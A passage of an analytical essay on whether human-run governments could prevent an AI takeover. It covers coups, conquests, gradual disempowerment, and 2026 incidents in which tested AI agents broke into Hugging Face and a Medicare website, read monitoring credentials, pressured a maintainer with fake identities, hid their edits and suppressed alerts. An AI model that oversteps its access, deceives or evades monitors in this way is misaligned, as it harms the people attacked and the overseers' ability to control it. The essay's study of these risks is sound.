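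Cotra and Lee would both track how many humanoid robots companies make and how well the robots work. Lee would also track how much they cost to repair, and Cotra would track how many people AI systems still depend on. Specialised machines could greatly reduce that number even if humanoid robots fell short of expectations.

For at least the next few years, an AI that understood its dependence on human labour would have a strong reason not to kill everyone. It would have less reason to delay a takeover, because once in control it could order people to build the machines that would replace them.

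## Governments run by people in history and theory

An AI that still needed human workers would have to get people to obey it, and at present people mostly obey governments run by other people. Governments control armies, police forces, courts, currencies and the law. There are nearly 200 of them, staffed by people at every level. An AI that wanted to rule the world would have to defeat or win over many separate institutions, and someone in each might notice and refuse to help.

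Counting governments exaggerates this protection because they are very unequal in power. The United States and China account for about half of the world's military spending, so an AI that controlled both could probably overpower or intimidate most of the rest. It would not have to persuade every official, because a few people can surrender for a whole country, as Dutch commanders did in 1940. But the argument depends mainly on the few governments with the most capable AI systems keeping control of them, not on all 200 governments holding out.

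### The case that institutions will keep control

In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, April 2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists who advise policymakers on AI, make the fullest case that people will stay in control. They count technologies as important as electricity and the internet as "normal", and they object to treating AI as a separate species with a will of its own.

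Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, argue that new technology reaches society in four stages, each with its own speed limit: researchers develop a capability, companies turn it into products, individuals learn to use them, and organisations and laws change to fit. Air traffic control, for example, still runs on technology from the middle of the twentieth century, despite the enormous cost of not modernising it. On their account, AI does good or harm when someone deploys it, so people have many chances to step in between a laboratory advance and its effects on the world, even if laboratory progress speeds up.

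They expect people and organisations to keep most of the control, and many jobs to increasingly involve controlling AI. They call this the "median outcome" and give no probabilities.

The guide separates the argument that adoption will be slow from the argument that people can control even a misaligned AI by limiting its access, monitoring it and requiring approval for risky actions. Readers often treat the two as one. Such control doesn't seem particularly hard to Narayanan and Kapoor.

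Slow adoption protects people only from AI systems that wait for permission. A hospital takes years to change how it works, but an AI that had stolen the hospital's passwords could act without the hospital's approval. Adoption can also be fast during a war. Ukraine made a few thousand drones in 2022 and more than a million in 2024. Armies and intelligence agencies may therefore hand work to AI much sooner than the rest of government. The case for lasting human control has to rest mostly on the second argument, that people can control AI systems even when they haven't got the systems' goals right.

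Scott Alexander, a co-author of *AI 2027*, thinks the dispute depends on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design better AI systems. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that an AI cannot remove obstacles in the outside world by improving its own design. In a footnote, though, they accept that their whole thesis might be wrong, and say this is more likely if AI achieves recursive self-improvement. Another critic, oliviahelens, argues in *AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026) that gradual effects would not show that AI resembles earlier technologies. Electricity also spread gradually, but there was no risk of it misleading an inspector.

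The two camps have since agreed, in *Common ground between AI 2027 & AI as normal technology* (Kapoor et al., 2025), that people should prevent AI from autonomously controlling critical systems. So even the people most confident in institutions think governments have to make this choice and stick to it.

In Persuasion's *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn’t All That Revolutionary* (2026), Narayanan still said that the big changes would take decades. But his side now puts more emphasis on repairing institutions. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) describe institutions as a source of stability that needs serious reform, and resilience as the most neglected of society's defences. They also want more evidence on the prospects of recursive self-improvement. On this view, institutions can protect people if people strengthen them. The doubter's argument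 needs more than that, because it assumes officials would notice a takeover attempt and stop it in time.

### Conquests by small forces

Kokotajlo, who led the writing of *AI 2027*, has long argued that small forces can overthrow governments that look secure. In *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover* (2020), he disputes the idea that an AI would need more power than the rest of the world combined to take over.

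Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 soldiers and took the Aztec capital, Tenochtitlan, two years later. Francisco Pizarro entered Inca territory in 1532 with 168 soldiers and captured the emperor within months. Afonso de Albuquerque seized several of the main ports of the Indian Ocean for Portugal between 1507 and 1515 with a few thousand men at most.

All three had some better technology, which Kokotajlo thinks explains an important part of their success but not all of it. He thinks they also had an edge in strategy and diplomacy, because they had learned from earlier conquests and their opponents had never met anyone like them. An AI might similarly take over without any astonishing new weapon, for example by advising one human faction in a war against another and becoming that faction's real ruler.

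Historians put more weight on local allies and disease. For the final attack on Tenochtitlan, Cortés had about 1,000 Spanish soldiers and between 80,000 and 200,000 local warriors. Many of these allies came from Tlaxcala, a state that had fought the Aztecs for decades. In *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest* (2003), Matthew Restall attributes the Spanish victories mainly to disease, divisions among Indigenous peoples and steel weapons.

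When critics pointed out that epidemics had helped the conquistadors, Kokotajlo at first limited his conclusion to times of chaos. He dropped that limit after reading several histories of the conquests. In a later talk, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, he reported that his overall opinion had not changed. Afonso is a good reply to the critics because he succeeded without the help of disease. But he took ports rather than empires, and he failed to take Aden in 1513.

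The other difficulty is that failed attempts are rarely cited as precedents. In 1528, Pánfilo de Narváez led about 300 men into Florida, hoping to repeat Cortés's success. Four members of the expedition reached Mexico eight years later. The three famous cases prove that a small force can sometimes conquer a large state, but they can't be used to estimate how often this happens.

Having many independent governments in central Mexico made the Spanish conquest easier, because Cortés could recruit some of them as allies. Each city made its own decision, and many chose to help the Spanish against the Aztecs, an enemy they already knew. The Spanish later broke their treaties and ruled all the cities. An AI could offer the same kind of alliance to a government that feared its neighbour more than it feared the AI.

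Governments today have one advantage over the Incas, who apparently knew nothing of what had happened in Mexico eleven years earlier. If an AI betrayed one country, the others would hear about it within hours, unless the AI controlled the news.

### Why coups fail

A coup is a closer comparison than a foreign conquest, because its leaders take over a working state instead of destroying it. The political scientists Jonathan Powell and Clayton Thyne counted 457 coup attempts between 1950 and 2010, of which 227, about half, succeeded. They included only open, illegal attempts by soldiers or other members of the state elite to remove the head of government, and counted an attempt as successful if the plotters held power for at least seven days.

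People staffed every one of those governments, so human staff clearly don't guarantee a government's safety. But the figure is weak evidence about a typical plotter's odds, because plotters who expect to fail usually don't try, and most of the attempts took place in poor countries or new states.

In *Seizing Power* (2014), Naunihal Singh argues that soldiers on both sides of a coup mostly want to avoid fighting each other, and each tries to join whichever side the others will join. Plotters therefore win by making everyone believe they have already won, which is why they hurry to the radio station. Generals can create that belief more easily than sergeants can. In Singh's data, about two thirds of coups led from the top of the armed forces succeeded, compared with under a third of those led by the lowest ranks.

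The same mechanism can defeat a coup. In April 1961, four retired French generals seized Algiers. President de Gaulle told soldiers over the radio to disobey them. Conscripts heard him on transistor sets, many refused to cooperate, and the coup collapsed within days. During the coup attempt in Moscow in August 1991, officers of an elite KGB unit refused to storm the Russian parliament. Civilians can refuse too. When Wolfgang Kapp declared himself chancellor in Berlin in March 1920, civil servants ignored his orders, the central bank would not give him money, and workers went on strike. He fled after four days.

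A simple model shows how much protection refusal gives. If a plot needs the help of n commanders, and each independently has a 20% chance of refusing, the chance that all of them help is 0.8ⁿ.

| Commanders whose help the plot needs | Chance that none refuses |
|---|---|
| 10 | 11% |
| 5 | 33% |
| 2 | 64% |
| 0 | 100% |

Singh's work is a reason not to assume that the commanders decide independently. If all the commanders follow the same rumour about who is winning, they will all refuse or all help, and the chance that they help is 80% whether the plot needs two of them or ten. An AI that controlled what commanders heard could get close to that without winning over any of them individually.

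### Coups aided by AI

AI could also reduce the number of people whose help a plot needs. Davidson, Finnveden and Rose Hadshar examine this danger in *AI-enabled coups* (2025). Anyone who seizes power today needs many helpers, who can refuse. Replacing soldiers, police officers and officials with AI systems would remove this check, and the paper describes three ways someone might exploit the change.

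A head of state might fill the armed forces and civil service with AI systems that obey the leader personally. Insiders at an AI company, or spies, might secretly train a system to serve them, and it could pass this loyalty on to the systems it helped build. Or a few people might have sole access to AI much more capable than anyone else's, and use it to plan a coup, develop weapons or manipulate opponents.

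A leader who already holds office may still need soldiers to obey orders. On the night of 3 December 2024, South Korean President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law, and troops broke into the parliament building. A special forces commander later testified that he had received an order to drag lawmakers out and had not carried it out. The lawmakers voted the decree down in under three hours, and Yoon lifted it before dawn. Robots built to obey the president might have removed the lawmakers before they could vote.

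Davidson and his co-authors propose that developers train AI systems to refuse to help with coups, that independent experts check the systems for hidden loyalties, and that no small group have sole access to the best ones. The first proposal has a drawback, because a military AI that refuses illegal orders has to judge which orders are illegal, and people would have trouble telling an honest refusal from an excuse. Spreading access gives more people the means to do harm. Checking for hidden loyalties has neither drawback and would also help catch AI systems that secretly pursue goals of their own.

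If a coup of this kind succeeded, people would still hold office, and the AI would be doing what someone asked rather than taking over. But almost everyone else would have lost their say in government, perhaps permanently.

One commenter on the report thought a successful coup of this kind would be evidence that alignment was working, because the AI would have won a country and handed it to the person who gave the orders. But the leader of the coup would have to trust the AI to seize power, and could not easily use people to control it while it did so. The commenter therefore thought that attempted coups would make it much easier for a misaligned AI to seize power for itself.

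Suppose that without any coups, the chance of an AI takeover is 20%. If human coups happened in a random tenth of cases and prevented an AI takeover each time, the chance would fall to 18%. On the commenter's view, it would fall by less, or even rise, because the coups would mostly replace futures in which nobody took over. This matters for any official who would give one person control of all AI in the hope of keeping it under human control.

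### Why states might stop serving people

People might lose power without a coup or a conquest. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that elections are only one of the reasons why governments look after people, and perhaps not the most important. Their argument about states runs roughly as follows:

1. States need their people to pay taxes, do the work and serve in the army, so rulers have a reason to educate them, protect them and give them some say.
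2. AI could supply the income, the work and the soldiers.
3. Rivalry with other states and the wish to save money push governments to let it.
4. Governments then lose much of their reason to serve people, and people lose the means to make them.
5. The same thing happens in the economy and in culture, so that none of these can put the others right.
6. In the end people may be unable to recover their influence.

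No AI has to plot against anyone for this to happen, and every system may do exactly what its owner asks.

Workers' share of American national income has stayed near 60% for over a century, and in rich countries about half of all tax revenue comes from personal income taxes and social security contributions. A general strike therefore threatens much of a government's revenue, but a government could ignore the strike if AI companies paid 95% of the taxes.

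Armies restrain governments because individual soldiers can refuse orders, and because a ruler who mistreats the people soldiers come from risks losing the whole army. Machines that replaced soldiers would have no relatives among the population. Kulveit and colleagues add that AI could help a government predict protests and stop them before they grew.

Kulveit and colleagues expect readers to object that people would notice the problem and use one institution to correct another. Voters could make the state tax AI profits and share out the money, for example. They answer that this would only shift the problem to the state. People who once supported the state with their taxes would depend on it for their income, which would give it new power over them. They add that companies can spend their new wealth on lobbying against any such plan.

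This reply is weaker if people act early. A country could pass the tax, put the money in a fund in which each citizen owns a share, and protect the fund in its constitution while citizens still had the power to do so. A later government might break those rules, but it would have to do so openly. Kulveit and colleagues propose measuring and strengthening human influence, though they say nobody has a concrete and plausible plan for stopping the process.

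### The evidence from oil states

Kulveit and colleagues compare the future they fear with rentier states, which fund themselves from sources such as oil instead of taxing their people. Kuwait, for example, gets around 90% of its government revenue from oil and does not tax its citizens' income. In 2024 the emir dissolved its elected parliament and suspended parts of the constitution for up to four years. But Kuwait had relied on oil revenue for most of the six decades since it first elected a parliament.

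Political scientists disagree about whether oil harms democracy. Michael Ross compared 113 countries between 1971 and 1997 and found that the ones that depended more on oil exports were less democratic. In 2011, Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo objected that such countries might differ from others in ways that had nothing to do with oil. They instead compared each country with its own past, in some cases back to 1800, and found no sign that relying more on oil made governments more authoritarian.

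Ross and Jørgen Juel Andersen reanalysed those data in 2014 and found a harmful effect, but only from about 1980. Foreign companies had kept much of the profit until the 1970s, when governments nationalised the industry and took the profit for themselves. This fits the theory well, since the effect should depend on whether the ruler gets the money. But it is also the sort of explanation that researchers can find after the fact, so I would not put much weight on it alone.

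Norway was already a stable democracy when it found oil in 1969, and it has remained one. A country that has strong institutions before oil money arrives may therefore keep them, which is encouraging for democracies now adopting AI. But every oil state still needs people for its army, police and offices. AI could replace those people too, so it might do more harm than oil ever has.

Qatar poses the opposite problem for the theory. Little more than a tenth of its residents are citizens, and the state hardly needs their taxes or labour, yet it gives them free health care and education and employs many of them in well-paid government jobs. Migrants do most of the work and have far fewer rights. Slave owners also depended completely on the people they mistreated. Being useful to the powerful seems to protect people only if they can withhold what they provide, and people who aren't useful can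 do well if the rulers see them as their own.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points out that accounts of gradual disempowerment assume uninterrupted progress in AI. If progress stopped for 20 years, voters and courts would have time to adapt. But governments would still compete with each other, using the AI they already had, so a pause would help most if it came before AI could replace most workers and soldiers.

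Farrell and Shalizi (2026), in *AI as Social Technology*, complain that writers about AGI treat it as a solvent for human institutions. This is a fair criticism of some predictions, but not of Kulveit and colleagues, who expect institutions to survive while no longer working for people. Antoine Vergne, who organises public consultations, argues in Imagining the Digital Future's *The Essays* that the structures people build around AI, rather than its capabilities, will determine the future. That is true only while people still have the power to build those structures. Predd, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates*, treat meaningful human agency as something people have yet to secure, and think they can secure it only if relations between rivals are stable enough.

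Kulveit and colleagues think disempowerment could plausibly end in extinction, because AI systems might outcompete people for land, energy and raw materials until even necessities became unaffordable. Their co-author David Krueger (2026) thinks complete disempowerment and extinction, whether sudden or gradual, could be more likely than not. But the theory supports the loss of influence much better than it supports extinction, because for everyone to die, every government would have to let its people starve, and every AI that cared even slightly about them would have to let it happen.

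### Who holds the office and who decides

People can keep every office in a government and still lose control of it. In 1757, Robert Clive of the British East India Company defeated the ruler of Bengal at Plassey, after one of the ruler's commanders, Mir Jafar, held back his troops. The Company made Mir Jafar ruler. He had the title and the court, but the Company replaced him in 1760 when he could not pay what it demanded, and put him back three years later.

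In September 2025, Albanian Prime Minister Edi Rama presented an AI program called Diella, which had the image of a woman in traditional dress, as a minister who would make public contracts free of corruption. The program had started as an assistant on the government's website. Opposition politicians called the appointment unconstitutional. Despite Diella's title, people kept the power, since Rama was legally responsible for the program and people at a state agency built and ran it. People could also still misuse that power, and that December prosecutors were investigating leaders of the same agency over rigged contracts.

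People ran Michigan's unemployment agency, but between 2013 and 2015 they used an automated system called MiDAS to identify fraud, often with no person checking the result. The state later reviewed about 22,000 cases that the system had decided alone and found that 93% of the fraud findings were wrong. Officials eventually stopped MiDAS, which was a simple program that did nothing to prevent this, but by then tens of thousands of people had faced false accusations.

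Requiring a person to approve each decision may change very little. In 2024, *+972 Magazine* reported, citing Israeli intelligence officers, that the Israeli army had used a system called Lavender to mark as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants, and that officers often spent about 20 seconds on each person before approving an attack. At that speed, one officer could approve the whole list in about five 40-hour weeks. The army denied using AI to identify militants, described the system as a database, and said that analysts examined each target independently.

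Other officials use AI only for advice. Sweden's prime minister, Ulf Kristersson, said in 2025 that he often asked chatbots for a second opinion. He can ignore the answer, and he has ministers, civil servants and a parliament to tell him when it is wrong. If they all asked the same chatbot, he would lose much of that protection, even if no law changed.

People can hand over decisions without losing control. Sienicki and Sienicki note that people may keep effective rights to decide, other options, and institutions that can revise the arrangement. Albania could drop Diella tomorrow, but an agency that had dismissed everyone who knew how to do the work by hand would find it much harder to drop its AI, even if the law allowed it.

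Governments could check whether their officials still make the decisions. An auditor could mix some recommendations known to be wrong with the real ones and count how many of the wrong ones the officials approve.

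## Responses to AI systems that acted without authorisation

The argument from human-run governments assumes that people would notice an AI takeover attempt and stop it in time. No AI is known to have attempted one, but several incidents in 2026 provide evidence about how quickly people notice and respond. The incidents involved AI agents, which are systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision.

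In June, an OpenAI agent got into non-public parts of a website that publishes statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. In July, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Later that month, agents in tests at the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tried to add malicious code to a real software project.

The table dates each stage and gives the number of days since the action began.

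| Stage | Hugging Face | Medicare website | AISI test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action begins | 11 July | 18 June | 25 July |
| Someone detects it | Hugging Face, about 13 July (2 days); OpenAI, 19 July (8 days) | Unknown | 28 July (3 days) |
| Someone identifies whose agents they are | 20 July (9 days) | By 10 September | 28 July (3 days) |
| Containment | 13 July at Hugging Face; from 19 July at OpenAI | Unknown | 28 July, about an hour after the alert |
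| A government learns of it | By 16 July (5 days) | 10 September (84 days) | 28 July (3 days) |

### Two months of warnings

OpenAI was measuring how well its agents could break into software, so it ran them without many of the safeguards that it includes in the versions it sells. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to look for answers to the test.

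The first warning signs came weeks before the attack. On 12 May, an agent posted a message for other agents that should have been working alone. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using the same message board and others using the internet without permission, but the leaders of the later security response did not grasp the extent of this activity. On 27 June, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), a monitoring tool raised an alert, and the staff on call decided the test did not need to stop. On 4 July, the agents were so active that they crashed an internal service. Staff repaired it and restarted the tests without understanding what the agents had been doing.

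OpenAI had 14 days between the June alert and the break-in, and 68 days between the first message and the day it began stopping the tests. Both its software and its staff had detected a problem, so the main failure was in how people responded.

Hugging Face responded faster with much less information. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), software that uses a language model to sort security alerts flagged the intrusion, and the company removed the attacker and rebuilt the affected machines. It then used AI to reconstruct the attack from more than 17,000 recorded events, in hours instead of days. The commercial models it tried first blocked its requests because their safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker, so it switched to an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. People stopped this break-in, but they depended on AI to do it quickly.

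By 16 July, Hugging Face had reported the attack to law enforcement, but neither it nor OpenAI knew whose agents were responsible. On 19 July, a security alert prompted OpenAI to begin stopping the tests, and the next day it linked its own agents to the attack. Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026) adds that OpenAI made the link only after contacting Hugging Face about exposed credentials. CTech's *OpenAI took days to realize its own AI agent breached Hugging Face* cites a Reuters report in which two sources said that OpenAI made the link only after Hugging Face had published its account. OpenAI alleged "several inaccuracies" in the report but would not specify them.

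In both versions, Hugging Face had stopped the attack about a week before OpenAI knew its agents were responsible. In its first public statement, on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) acknowledged that Hugging Face had already begun containing the attack when the two companies made contact.

Meanwhile, between 13 and 19 July, the agents gained administrator control of a research cluster on OpenAI's own network. Axios reports that they could read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for OpenAI's security monitoring tool. A system trying to avoid detection could have used such access to stop people from seeing what it was doing.

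OpenAI says that its current system for monitoring the agents' written reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. At the time, it used such monitoring on much of its other work, but not on these tests. The failure may be harder to fix than this suggests, because OpenAI improved the monitors after studying this incident, so their success on it is limited evidence of how they would handle an unfamiliar one.

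### An 84-day wait in Australia

The agent that got into the Medicare website was researching public spending on medicines, which did not require hacking. The AI Incident Database's *Services Australia* records that it bypassed repeated access blocks, read non-public files and wrote files to an internal server. Australian officials are not aware that it accessed any personal information.

OpenAI told the Australian government about the incident on 10 September, 84 days after the access. The government apparently had not discovered it through its own monitoring. On 24 July, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026), the country's cyber-intelligence agency, had issued a public notice about the risks of AI agents in response to the Hugging Face break-in. The notice came 36 days after an agent had been inside a government system and 48 days before officials heard about it.

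The record contains no evidence that a person or a monitoring system prevented serious harm in this case. The agent was trying to get spending figures, and it may have done little damage because doing more would not have helped it get them.

After the Hugging Face break-in, Toby Walsh, a professor of AI at the University of New South Wales, said in SBS News' *'Literally terrifying'* that people were "relying on the goodwill of OpenAI" to learn what was happening. OpenAI did tell Australia, but 12 weeks late, when the government could do little to stop the intrusion.

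### The maintainer who refused

AISI ran a hacking exercise 122 times with seven models, giving the agents internet access and switching off some of the developers' safeguards to find out what the models could do. AISI's *Incident Report* lists 19 unauthorised actions in 10 of the runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in 9 of its 43 runs (21%), and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs (3%). These percentages are poor estimates of how often the models misbehave, because most of the actions belonged to one sustained effort and later agents reused what an earlier one had left behind.

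In the most serious case, an agent proposed malicious code to a public software project and created fake identities to pressure a maintainer (someone who approves changes) to accept it. The maintainer refused. When people publicly challenged the proposal, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless and considered returning under another name.

On 28 July, AISI's general security monitoring flagged unusual data transfers. Staff began reviewing the activity within minutes and stopped every run within about an hour. But the agents had been acting without authorisation for three days, because nobody had built real-time monitoring for the exercise. AISI says that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on human vigilance rather than a reliable technical barrier.

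AISI disclosed the case publicly on 4 August, a week after the alert, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East. The government did not make AISI's staff available to comment, according to Scientific American, but AISI published a technical report and said it intended to have METR, an independent testing organisation, review the case.

The maintainer did what the doubters' argument needs people to do. However, refusal protects people less here than in a coup, which a single commander can sometimes stop by refusing. An agent trying to spread malicious code may need only one maintainer to accept. If each maintainer has a 99% chance of refusing and decides independently, the chance that 100 of them all refuse is:

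0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 37%

The agent would then have a 63% chance of succeeding somewhere. Other safeguards might still catch the code afterwards, but individual vigilance becomes a weaker defence as an attacker makes more attempts.

### Pauses by companies

OpenAI deactivated the internal prototype that had led the attack on Hugging Face. For two weeks, it also paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, on its latest models intended for release. It kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. Anthropic, which had disclosed break-ins by its own models, said in August that it had paused some of its riskier training for several weeks and halted outside cybersecurity tests.

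OpenAI's changed rules also say that staff should pause an activity after one of the most severe alerts unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Applying this rule to the alert of 27 June might have stopped the tests two weeks before the break-in. The rule works only if someone classifies the alert as severe and staff are willing to interrupt expensive work.

Despite these measures, an agent in a training run got around restrictions on internet access on 20 September, nine weeks after OpenAI began stopping the July tests. The Press Trust of India reported that OpenAI stopped that run and announced a broader pause on training, testing and other uses of its most capable models with tools. The Associated Press instead linked the pause to earlier incidents in which agents had probed US government websites. OpenAI said it would resume training only when it was confident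 in its additional safeguards.

OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release to the public in October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably kept to what people had authorised it to do, according to a Wall Street Journal story that Reuters relayed on 28 September.

A company that delays a flagship product gives up money and may lose ground to its rivals, so these decisions are good evidence that people at OpenAI could still say no, but weaker evidence that people elsewhere will. No government is known to have ordered any of the pauses, and the companies decided for themselves when the danger had passed.

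Newsday's *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (2026) describes a lawsuit in which California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, cites two later OpenAI reports of continuing problems with supervising AI. In early October, the company reported that agents it used internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. A month later, it published research finding that AI models become harder to supervise as they become more capable.

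### Promises and legal powers

Governments responded with some new promises, but most of their power to compel companies came from laws that they already had.

On 25 September, the United States announced a regular dialogue with China and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. Four days later, President Trump and six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed a White House accord on internal controls and outside auditors. The accord is voluntary, and no court can enforce it. The channel could help each government understand an incident that crosses borders, but it does not oblige any company to report one.

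The European Union has much stronger powers. On 2 August 2026, 12 days after OpenAI disclosed its role in the break-in, the European Commission gained the power to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. It can demand documents, test a model and order a company to withdraw it from the European market. It can also fine the company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. But the Act generally exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market. The main model in the Hugging Face break-in was an internal prototype, so the strongest of these powers might not have applied to it.

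California's AI law, SB 53, has a different gap. The law took effect on 1 January 2026 (CalMatters, 2025) and requires developers of the most advanced models to report critical safety incidents to the state. The law firm O'Melveny notes that loss of control of a model counts only if it causes death or injury. Harm from a catastrophic risk also counts, but an analysis for the California State Assembly describes such risks as those that would cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. A break-in that hurts nobody could therefore fall outside both categories. The developer might still have to report it under another category if the model deceived the developer to get around its controls or monitoring.

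Another difficulty is that the reporting deadline starts only when a developer discovers an incident, so it does not make companies look for incidents. According to the law firm McGuireWoods (2025), developers have 15 days from discovery to report, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. If the law applied to the Hugging Face break-in and the clock started on 20 July, OpenAI would have had until 4 August. A company that took 80 days to discover an incident could report it 95 days after it happened and still comply. New York's RAISE Act does not take effect until 1 January 2027.

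State officials have used older and broader powers. Two weeks after OpenAI's disclosure, 15 state attorneys general told it to preserve its records of the break-in (Stan, 2026, *15 states put OpenAI on notice over the Hugging Face hack*). Alabama sent a subpoena, a legal demand for evidence, later in August. Delaware had also served one by early November (Baker, 2026, *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack*). Delaware had approved OpenAI's conversion to a for-profit company a year earlier.

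California went furthest, suing OpenAI on 16 November, 128 days after the break-in began, under its laws on unfair competition and public nuisance. *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) reports the state's allegation that OpenAI told investigators it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. OpenAI had made only 27 of these incidents public, according to SGGP's *Bang California kiện OpenAI vì vi phạm an ninh mạng*, a Vietnamese news article relaying an NBC report. OpenAI replied that the suit singled it out for a problem every major AI developer had found, and pointed to the technical report it had published and the independent one it had commissioned.

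California is asking for penalties of $2,500 per violation. If each of 80 incidents counted as one violation, the total would be $200,000, a trivial sum for OpenAI, though a court might count many more violations. The state has also asked for a court order to change how the company tests its models. This would matter much more than the penalties, but it will not restrict OpenAI unless a court grants it.

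The consumer organisation Public Citizen and other non-profits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and SpaceX in November to make them suspend further AI development. The Russian trade site Sostav describes the suit in *Власти Калифорнии подали иск против OpenAI из-за рисков для общественной безопасности*, citing the American outlet MediaPost.

### Whether people would stop a stronger system

There is a fair case for reassurance. People or their monitoring stopped the agents at Hugging Face and AISI, and neither incident caused known physical harm. The agents in the Hugging Face case wanted test answers, not power. Some of them even refused to join in when they saw what the others were doing. OpenAI had also left out protections that make a large difference. In later tests, using the instructions and software that surround the public version of ChatGPT cut the models' tendency to compromise computer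 systems by a factor of more than 100. (A hundredfold drop in the rate would still leave the same number of incidents if companies ran a hundred times as many agents.)

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also judged that current AI systems lacked the capabilities to cause a loss of control, which it defined as AI systems operating outside anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining it. California's complaint uses the term for much less serious events. The incidents at Hugging Face and AISI do not contradict the report's finding, because people regained control within days. But the report came out in February, before the summer's incidents, and it warned that AI systems were improving at relevant skills, including working autonomously, and that models had become better at distinguishing tests from real use.

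The case for concern is that the responses were slow. OpenAI had warnings for weeks and needed another company to stop its agents. Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (2026) relays a claim by Bloomberg's sources that the models did in hours what would have taken a human hacker weeks. A two-day response is fast enough against agents looking for test answers, but might be too slow against a system that needed only a few hours to gain control of something people could not take back.

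Successful containment also provides less evidence than it seems to. If people fail to contain a fraction f of incidents, and the incidents are independent, the chance that they contain n in a row is:

P(all contained) = (1 − f)ⁿ

If people failed to contain half of all incidents, they would still contain three in a row one time in eight. Even containing 80 incidents in a row would not rule out a failure rate of 2%, because that would happen about 20% of the time at that rate. There would then be about an even chance of at least one failure in the next 35 incidents.

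Even this calculation is too generous, because it assumes that future incidents will resemble past ones. People can count only the incidents they discover, and a system that is better at hiding is less likely to be in the record. A stronger system could also get past defences that had stopped every weaker one. A count of failed attempts does not show how close any of them came to succeeding, so AISI's admission that the margin was narrow is more informative than the fact that the attempts failed.

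The agents' aims matter as well as their skill. OpenAI learned much of what it knows about the break-in by reading the agents' reasoning and the messages they left for each other. A system trying to take over would have strong reason to write nothing incriminating and to behave well until it expected to win.

None of this proves that a stronger system would escape, since it would probably face better monitoring, defenders with stronger AI tools and staff who remembered the 2026 incidents. Contained incidents do not prove that the next system will be contained, but they can make people safer if they lead to repairs. Those repairs require people to understand what went wrong. For example, OpenAI finished rebuilding its crashed service on 8 July, and the agents were using it to exchange messages again the same day.

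## Forecasts of extinction and catastrophe

Researchers cannot work out the chance of an unprecedented disaster from incidents that people contained, so some have asked forecasters to estimate it. The largest such exercise was the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) ran from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants were 80 superforecasters (generalists with a proven record of accuracy on short-range questions) and 89 experts on various risks, including about 30 on AI.

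Participants worked in teams, revised their forecasts over four stages, and could win prizes for explaining their reasoning well. Forecasts about 2100 can't be checked for decades, so FRI used "reciprocal scoring" for the long-range questions. Each person also predicted what the other experts and superforecasters would say, and those who came closest scored highest. This gives people a reason to think carefully, but someone who shares a popular mistake can also score well.

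Hadshar and FRI summarised the results on AI. A catastrophe meant AI causing the deaths of more than 10% of people within five years, and extinction meant AI leaving fewer than 5,000 people alive. The table gives each group's median forecasts for both, and the extinction forecast divided by the catastrophe forecast.

| | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters: catastrophe | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
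| Superforecasters: extinction | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| Extinction as a share of catastrophe | 1% | 4% | 18% |
| AI experts: catastrophe | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| AI experts: extinction | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |
| Extinction as a share of catastrophe | 6% | 22% | 25% |

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that experts thought extinction by 2100 about eight times as likely as superforecasters did, and that four months of discussion barely changed either side's views.

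### Why forecasters expected survivors

Each team summarized its members' arguments. One team wrote that "killing all but 5,000 humans is incredibly difficult", and concluded that an AI would have to aim explicitly for extinction to cause it. Another team pointed out that two million people live in the Sahara, and that about 10,000 people belong to groups with no contact with the outside world. A third team thought an AI would have no more reason to exterminate remote villagers in Papua New Guinea than to exterminate raccoons.

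A fourth team argued that a single uncontacted tribe would be enough for humanity to survive even the worst bioweapon. This is true and gives a reason to expect survivors, but the tournament would still have counted it as extinction if only a tribe of 300 people survived, so the argument does not justify a low answer to FRI's question.

The obvious reply is that an AI could seek out the survivors. No team that Hadshar quotes argued this directly, though one answered that AGI would be "capable of developing technologies not currently contemplated". The same team suggested that an AI might remove oxygen from the air to stop metal from corroding. The team that mentioned raccoons also considered that an AI might cool the planet because computers run better in the cold. These examples are fanciful, but either change, like waste heat, would kill people in the Sahara without the AI having to find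 them.

### From catastrophe to extinction

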